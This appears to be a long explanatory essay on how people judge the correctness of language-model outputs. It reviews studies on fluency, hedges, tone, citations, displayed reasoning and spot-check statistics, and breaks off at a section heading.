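### Intuition as a basis for trust

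People often feel that an output is wrong but cannot name the fact it contradicts. One respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described following a "gut instinct" when answers seem strange. The study treats such intuition as a fast judgement based on experience, and proposes adding it to the recognised influences on how much people trust a language model. It recommends that users rely on intuition to detect hallucinations, especially when they cannot feasibly verify the output.

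The evidence for that advice is thin. Of the respondents who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and only 5%, or about six people, cited intuition or common sense. More importantly, people can only report the hallucinations they noticed, so the survey can't show how many others felt fine, and 14% of respondents weren't sure whether they had ever encountered one. The study cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that quick judgements can create an "illusion of validity", and notes that hallucinations may go undetected when people have little prior knowledge.

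Intuition is also likely to be weakest when people can't verify an answer, which is when the study most recommends it. These people are often new to the subject, so their intuition has little experience to draw on. Even a novice's bad feeling about an answer is still worth following up.

### How far expertise protects

Expertise helps people judge whether an output is plausible, and in some experiments the benefit is clear. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people diagnosed skin diseases with an AI system that explained its suggestions. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes the laypeople's gains largely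 to deference. They followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, while the physicians could compare its suggestion with their own diagnosis.

Partial expertise may not be enough to recognise a wrong AI answer. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* summarises a trial by Teng and colleagues, in which medical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. Some worked without AI, some had reliable AI assistance, and some had AI assistance that sounded authoritative but was flawed. The flawed explanations made students significantly less accurate than those working alone, and the correct explanations did not improve accuracy. The students presumably knew enough to reach many of the right diagnoses unaided, but plausible arguments for wrong ones still swayed them. In other experiments, qualified physicians and teachers have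 also accepted wrong advice.

Even an expert who resists bad advice is an expert in only a few subjects, and people often ask chatbots about the others. If an expert catches 70% of errors within their field but only 20% outside it, and half of their questions fall outside it, they catch 45% overall. With e at 10% and f at 5%, the residual error rate rises from 3.4% to about 6%. Their confidence may not fall accordingly, particularly in a neighbouring field where the vocabulary is familiar.

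Within their own field, experts know principles and typical cases better than particulars. A historian may know a period well without remembering which page a quotation is on, so a wrong page number will look as plausible as the right one. Knowledge of typical cases can even make an error more convincing. The summary of the tenant's lease would seem ordinary to a property lawyer, because many leases let either side give three months' notice. The lawyer would know where to look for the notice clause, but would still have to open the lease to find the mistake.

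## Fluency, confidence, length and polish as signs of correctness

Readers who know little about a subject can still react to how an answer is written. A *surface cue* is a feature of presentation, such as fluency, length, tone or layout, that readers take as a sign of correctness. The tenant can't tell whether the lease summary's sentence about notice is true, but they can see that it is clear, confident and neatly laid out. These cues help the tenant only if correct summaries have them more often than wrong ones.

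### Processing fluency and the truth effect

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, even if the ease has nothing to do with its content. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones slightly more often. The effect was about 0.13 standard deviations. A shift of that size in a reader's impressions would raise the share of false statements they accept from half to about 55%.

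People also rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *truth effect*. One possible explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake the ease for truth. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit Reber and Schwarz with the first test of this explanation. Repetition has a larger effect than colour, averaging 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies, which would raise the reader's 50% to about 69%. Readers may therefore be more likely to believe a wrong figure if a chatbot repeats it in its introduction, table and conclusion, though these experiments used isolated statements and not long answers.

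In signal detection terms, when true and false statements are equally easy to process, that ease makes people less likely to reject either. It lowers both d and f without improving people's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

People seem to learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, because, according to *Reversing the Truth Effect*, the two have usually gone together. In one of its experiments, a learning phase reversed this relationship, and participants then rated easily processed statements as less true. In another, participants applied what they had learned from colour contrast to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

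People could therefore unlearn the habit for chatbots, but probably only if they find out which answers were wrong, and the tenant does not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions and then talked to an AI assistant that could change their minds. When they received feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the assistant's advice changed as feedback accumulated. In a repeat of the experiment with psychology students and no feedback, reliance did not change systematically with the number of conversations.

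### Polish from people and from models

Polish is some evidence of correctness when a person wrote the text. Someone who produces a clear, well-organised report on a contract has usually spent time on it, and an author who hasn't understood the contract will often be vague or misuse terms. Suppose that 10% of such reports are wrong, and that 80% of the correct reports are polished but only 30% of the wrong ones are. Of 1,000 reports, 720 correct ones and 30 wrong ones are polished. If a reader accepts only polished reports, 4% of the reports they accept will be wrong.

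A language model can write smoothly about a contract whether or not it has the terms right. If 98% of its reports are polished in either case, a reader who accepts only polished reports will accept 882 of 900 correct reports and 98 of 100 wrong ones. Of the reports they accept, 10% are wrong, the same as if they had accepted everything.

Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares using AI to consulting a doctor who has never seen a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations might still be persuasive, but how they sound would no longer be a reason to believe them. This doesn't mean the diagnoses would be wrong.

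### The model's confidence and the reader's

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities give some information about which answers are likely to be right, and researchers can read them, but users rarely see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people reading the answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

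GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether each of its trivia answers was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

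The study measures calibration error and discrimination. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If readers are 90% sure of a set of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 0.30. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

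| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers of usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers of usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

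With the usual explanations, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy, probably in part because of the choice of questions. To cover every level of confidence, the researchers included many questions that the models found hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. Readers who expected its normal accuracy would have overrated it on this set however carefully they read. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

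In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination) averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers treat as moderate evidence of no difference. Because the researchers set the length themselves, the experiment shows that longer explanations caused the higher confidence.

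A long explanation also gives readers more claims to test, which should help those who know the subject, but these readers mostly didn't know it. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Length may even interfere with careful reading, since learners in the study by Li, Song and colleagues caught more logical errors when the chatbot was less wordy.

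The rows for matched wording simulate a model whose stated confidence agrees with its internal confidence. No participant used such a model. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two agreed, and they chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would with fixed cut-offs. For GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.69 with the best cut-offs and averaged 0.65 across all those they tried, which is still an improvement on 0.59.

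Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could now recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. Outside the laboratory they could have looked it up, so being better at recognising doubtful answers would help them there.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two possible reasons why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. Training on human ratings may reward confident, detailed explanations, or a model that has already written an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it.

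### Hedges and confident phrases

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists the share of people who relied on an answer for each of many opening phrases. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The listed percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart despite their similar meanings.

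*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges in AI answers make people more accurate. The study asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a search engine built on a language model, and half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". This group got about 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% in a group that saw no hedges. A group that saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") got 68% right, which was not a significant improvement.

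The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, participants rejected 52% of wrong answers with a hedge and 44% of those without. They rejected 11% of correct answers with a hedge and 8% of those without. These figures give a d′ of about 1.3 in both cases, so the hedges seem to have made people warier but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The wariness was still of some use, because participants reported doing their own web search for about 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others.

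People with no AI answers did slightly better than any other group, at 74%. They reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw answers without hedges. The AI was wrong half the time, and a more accurate one would probably have beaten their searches. Still, the result suggests that a ready-made answer can do harm because people stop looking for a better one.

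Hedges can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if models hedge mainly when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open-weight models in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked 142 factual questions in full and again with a crucial detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would therefore have a d of about 25% and an f of 11%. If 10% of answers were wrong, this would lower the residual error rate only to 8.6%. The models' wording scored 0.56 on the measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers.

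The incomplete questions are a harder test because a model that answers one has to guess what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers told the models to answer concisely and set their reasoning to low or off, so the models might hedge more in ordinary use.

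Well-placed hedges help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle task and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the last piece had been placed correctly. When the messages were generic, participants rated correct and wrong placements the same. When the messages were hedged, participants rated correct placements 27.7 points higher, about as large a gap as when they could see the board (26.6). The gap was only 8.8 points in an exploratory "self-hedged" condition where the messages sounded just as unsure, which suggests that hedging helps little unless it falls mostly on wrong answers.

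### Conversational tone

A friendly, personal tone is not evidence of correctness, but it can make false information more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, an assumption called the "negative machine heuristic".

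In the same experiment, some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to press a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to press one, and the rest had neither a warning nor a button. Seeing the icon alone did not make participants more sceptical, but pressing a button did. Of those who could choose, nearly half verified the information.

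Liao and Sundar assigned the tone at random, so tone caused the difference in credibility. The effect of the optional button is harder to interpret because people who already doubted the answer were probably more likely to press it. The required button avoids this problem because everyone given it had to press it. Because every answer in the experiment was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Participants might have become just as sceptical of a correct answer, depending on what the check told them.

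Two experiments by another team on a similar question had differing results. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A warm version began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (β = 0.72, odds ratio ≈ 2.05). But accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly between versions. Each question had two other wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick a wrong one.

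Participants could also search the web. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer predicted whether they visited other websites. That depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none.

In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by contrast, warmth alone made an AI assistant less persuasive. The 407 participants read experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Their confidence in the experts fell most when the assistant was neutral in tone and did not tailor its explanations to their backgrounds. Tailoring alone also made the assistant less persuasive, but combining it with warmth made up for the loss. In every version, most participants who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it, and neither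 warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how many did. The scenario had no right answer, so the study measured persuasion and not whether people catch errors. Still, it suggests that a warm tone doesn't always make an assistant more persuasive, and that an assistant with a plain tone can still change people's minds.

### Work that looks finished

Chatbots also produce documents, working apps and code, which can look complete in a way that a chat reply doesn't. In its AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, Anthropic compared how people treat these outputs with how they treat chat replies. "Fluency" here means skill at working with AI, not ease of reading. Anthropic used language models to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January. Claude produced an *artifact*, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, in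 12.3% of them.

| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

People who asked for artifacts gave more instructions but evaluated the results less, at least within the chat. This is more surprising because they also refined their work more often, and across the whole sample, users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context. Longer conversations may explain part of that difference, since they leave more room for every kind of behaviour.

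Anthropic offers three explanations for the drop in evaluation. Users may treat polished output as finished. They may care less about factual precision in tasks like interface design than in tasks like legal analysis. Or they may check the output outside the chat. Finding a bug by running a program is a better check than asking the chatbot to explain itself, but the index counts only the second.

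We can't separate these explanations using the index, because people who asked for artifacts also had different tasks from those who didn't. Reber and Schwarz could attribute their result to colour because they chose the colours. To test polish the same way, researchers could give people the same draft, with the same planted errors, as either plain text or a finished document, and count the errors each group found.

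## Citations, explanations and displayed reasoning

Many chatbots and search engines attach sources to their answers, usually as numbered links. Readers can open a link and compare the page with the answer, but even those who don't may trust the answer more because the citation makes it seem likely to hold up if checked.

Suppose a search engine's AI summary states that US citizens can stay in France for 90 days without a visa, and cites a government page. A full check of the citation answers four questions:

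- Does the page exist?
- Is it reliable, which here means official and up to date?
- Does it support the claim?
- Does it add anything important that the summary leaves out?

When an AI cites a page on how long a traveller can stay in an EU country, the most important check is whether its answer leaves out conditions that affect that traveller. Suppose the AI answers "90 days" and cites an official page that gives that figure. The limit is 90 days in any 180, and days spent in most other EU countries count towards it, so a traveller who has just spent 60 days in Italy has only 30 left. A traveller who checked only that the page was real, official and said 90 days could still overstay.

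A model that searches the web can link to pages it has retrieved, but one that writes references from memory can invent them. Invented references have appeared in court filings and academic papers.

Establishing whether the cited pages are reliable is harder. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. On an index of credibility ratings from 0 to 1, the cited websites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same pages. But the index covered only 60% of the citations, and the rest were mostly social media and companies' own sites. *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit of four AI search engines, sent each one 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. Software for detecting AI-written text classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, according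 to *User First Intelligence* (2026). Such software makes mistakes. An AI-written page may be correct, but it could also contain the error that the reader hopes to rule out.

To measure support, Xu and colleagues had a language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% as unsupported. For 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages contradicted each other. One summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 7.0%, no page that the team checked addressed the claim. Unsupported claims can still be true, and some of these may have had support on social media pages, which the team could not check. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone received about 13% of the citations.

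The average summary contained 13 claims, about 1.4 of them unsupported. The credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so a reputable name next to a sentence does not show that the source supports it.

The median summary in this sample cited eight pages, and *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found averages of about seven per answer for ChatGPT and 16 for Perplexity, an AI search engine. At two minutes a page, checking every cited page would take about 14 minutes for a ChatGPT answer and 32 for a Perplexity answer. Readers can save most of that time by checking only the claim they intend to act on.

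### How often people open sources

In ordinary use, people almost never open the cited pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and on 15% when there was none. The analysis counted only the first three cited links, so the true rate of clicks on citations may be slightly higher than 1%.

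So few people open sources that nearly all unsupported claims would go unnoticed, even if everyone who opened a source spotted every one, unless people mostly open sources when a summary is wrong. But many searches don't need checking, because little depends on the answer or the user already half knows it.

People may also click less because the searches that produce summaries differ from other searches, for example by being questions more often. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* by reanalysing Pew's data. The drop in clicks on results remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and for differences between people.

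A later experiment gives stronger causal evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries from Google's results. On searches that would normally produce a summary, this group clicked an average of 0.61 unpaid results, while the group that saw summaries as usual clicked 0.38, or 38% fewer. In a revised analysis presented in July, Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at 39.8%. Summaries therefore reduce how often people see a claim in its original context. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, so people don't seem to miss that context.

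UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. That figure includes searches with no AI summary, so it doesn't measure how often people open citations.

People check sources more often in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded whether participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded clicks in an online experiment and also watched a smaller group think aloud as they worked.

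| Setting | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a cited link | 1% of visits |
| Online experiment (Ding and colleagues) | Hovering over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| Online experiment (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 26% of answers with sources |
| Think-aloud sessions (Kim and colleagues) | Checking a source | 64% of answers with sources |

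Kim and colleagues asked participants not to run their own web searches, so the links were their only outside evidence. Participants were also asked to find the right answer, whereas someone using Google may only want a rough idea. Even so, 189 of the 308 people in the online experiment never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one every time they could.

### Citations as reassurance

Ding and colleagues tested whether citations raise trust regardless of what they link to. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw "valid" citations, while others saw citations the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions. A citation counted as valid if the page came up when the researchers searched Google for the text of the finished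 answer, but nobody confirmed that the page supported the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

The paper's figures only weakly support its conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In its regression, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points over no citations is small enough to be chance, given the number of ratings and how much they varied. Some participants probably noticed that the cited addresses had nothing to do with their question, but those who hovered over a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

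Participants who hovered over citations gave lower ratings. They may have found something wrong, or hovered because they already doubted the answer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't record whether the answers were correct.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger group of users. On the study's website, people typed a request, received answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks, then used a statistical model to estimate how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning, after allowing for how good each AI model is overall. If a feature has coefficient β, an answer's odds of winning are multiplied by exp(β) for each standard deviation by which it exceeds the other answer on that feature.

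Answers with more citations tended to win (β = 0.21, or about 23% higher odds). For around 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the statement next to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant, which voters can't tell without opening the links. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient (0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant association with winning.

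These are correlations, and answer length may explain part of the result, because voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations. A vote also records which answer someone liked, not whether they thought it was true. Voters tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media over those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events.

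### Effects on right and wrong answers

Whether citations and explanations help depends on how they affect people's acceptance of right answers and of wrong ones. Kim and colleagues studied both effects, using *explanation* to mean the supporting detail that a chatbot adds to its answer.

In initial think-aloud sessions, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. This changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19.

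Sources were more useful. Participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times across both rounds, seven of them after checking sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant discovered this only by checking the sources. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

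In the online experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
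| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, people accepted wrong AI answers more often than right ones when the answers came with neither explanations nor sources. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

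The improvement was modest. When Theta was wrong and participants opened a source, 37% of them reached the right answer, compared with 24% of those who had links but didn't open them. Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

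Sources without an explanation gave the highest overall accuracy, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, people would be right about 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. Sources alone would do better only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time. Neither version filters out many errors. At a 10% error rate, 9.4% of accepted answers would be wrong with sources alone, and 9.7% with both.

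Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 70% of such answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers did not insert the contradictions, so other differences between the questions could have contributed to the lower acceptance rate.

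### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

Like polished writing, a convincing explanation from a model is weak evidence that its answer is right. For each question, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it supplied an explanation both times. When the responses included no sources, participants rated how well they justified their answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

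Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants rejected far fewer wrong answers with a language model's explanation than with the full article.

An explanation can still help a reader who checks its claims. The population figures for Brazil were enough to expose the error, while a bare "yes" would have given the reader nothing to check. This fits the argument that explanations help only when they make checking possible.

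People can also mistake an explanation for a record of how the model reached its answer. A model may reach an answer one way and then describe another, as someone might guess a sum correctly and then write out the textbook method. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. Users can't reliably judge this from the text. Yet nine of the 16 think-aloud participants took ChatGPT's responses to be at least partly faithful, especially when the responses included sources or step-by-step working. A few participants with technical knowledge of language models firmly disagreed.

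Citations raise the same issue. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that people assume a cited document influenced the statement it accompanies, even though the model may have written the statement without using the document. This matters more for readers who take the link as proof that the model looked the fact up than for those who open the page, because a page that supports the claim is evidence for it whatever the model did.

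### Displayed reasoning

Some AI systems show intermediate steps, such as written reasoning, calculations and computer code, as well as a final answer. Like any other explanation, written reasoning may not describe how the system reached its answer. But code that the system has run shows exactly how it got a particular number. Readers who understand the code can check it for mistakes, while others may see it as just another sign of rigour.

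In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed how people use such steps. They built a browser extension for checking statistical claims in news articles against the underlying data, and asked 22 people to use it on an article about films. An automatic checker, powered by GPT-4.1, wrote and ran code, drew a chart and gave a verdict. Users could expand the checker's steps, question a chatbot, browse the data in a table or build their own charts.

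Six of the 22 participants described trusting the AI more when they could see its reasoning. One of them preferred the automatic checker because seeing the steps made it feel "more controllable". Another read the chatbot's code closely to test its logic. Of these two, only the second described a check that could have revealed a mistake.

The researchers wrote six claims into the article and knew the correct verdict on each. In 79 cases, they could compare both the participant's verdict and the automatic checker's with the correct one.

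| Correct verdict | Automatic checker agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Claim is misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Data cannot settle the claim | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Participants did slightly better than the checker but missed about half of the misleading claims. Their confidence still averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all verdicts. Most of the misjudgements concerned the claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on dramas having the highest average rating. Code can correctly confirm that average, but the data could not show a universal preference, so a reader who follows only the calculation will miss the error.

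Participants rarely relied on displayed steps alone. On 55 occasions, they opened the chart builder after the automatic checker had finished, and ten treated a chart they had made themselves as decisive. Twelve said they trusted the AI more when different tools agreed and less when the tools disagreed. One noticed that the checker and the chatbot had calculated different correlations for the same data, and another stopped using the checker after it gave a wrong verdict.

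The study had no group that saw verdicts without the steps, so it can't show whether visible reasoning helped people catch errors or only made them more trusting. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since most used AI daily and had experience with charts and data. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lim and Perrault that did measure performance. It tested five kinds of explanation in automated fact-checking, and only one improved people's judgements, marginally.

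## Spot checks by users and deployers

People who lack the time to check a whole output often do a *spot check*, in which they check a few items and infer the quality of the rest. For example, a curator whose museum used a chatbot to transcribe 5,000 handwritten catalogue cards might compare ten transcriptions with the cards, find no mistakes, and put all 5,000 online. End users do a spot check when they look up two figures in a report, and deployers do one when they read a few of the thousands of answers their system has given.

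### What a clean sample shows

With an error rate of e, and a detection rate of d on the cards the curator checks, a card picked at random has a chance of e × d of revealing a mistake, and a chance of 1 − e × d of passing. All n cards pass with a probability of (1 − e × d)^n, so the chance of catching at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − e × d)^n

If 100 of the 5,000 transcriptions (2%) are wrong and the curator notices every mistake on the cards they check, checking ten cards gives them only an 18% chance of finding a mistake. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 149 cards, or 249 if they notice only 60% of mistakes. They may notice fewer than they expect, since people tend to miss rare errors.

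The same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. If the curator notices every mistake, we find it by solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, so e ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30 clean cards, the error rate could still be about 3/30, or 10%. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. A curator who notices only a fraction d of mistakes has to divide the limit by d.

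| Random cards checked | Chance of catching a mistake if 2% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if all pass | The same, if the curator notices 60% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 43% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1% | 1.7% |

Checking ten cards is still enough to catch a very unreliable system. If the chatbot misread the handwriting on 30% of the cards, ten careful checks would reveal at least one mistake 97% of the time.

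These numbers would be the same for 500,000 cards, but they change when the output is short. Suppose a report contains 40 figures and one is wrong. Checking ten at random finds the error 25% of the time. A reader who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to check 38, and may as well check all 40.

When a random sample contains errors, their share gives an estimate of the overall error rate. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked what a language model had extracted from 200 random segments of text. The model failed to respond on two segments and was accurate on 73.23% of the rest. This figure is deliberately cautious because it uses the higher of the two students' error counts. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points either way.

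Splitting a sample into small groups weakens the evidence about each group. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI feedback on proposed US regulations, used language models to supply every label. One of the researchers checked ten labels from each of 11 steps and upheld 97 of the 102 they could decide on. But ten labels are too few to show that any one step is reliable, because a step could have an error rate of 26% even if all ten were correct. Nine other steps had no check. The researcher also saw the model's label before making a judgment, which probably made agreement more likely.

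### How everyday checks differ from random ones

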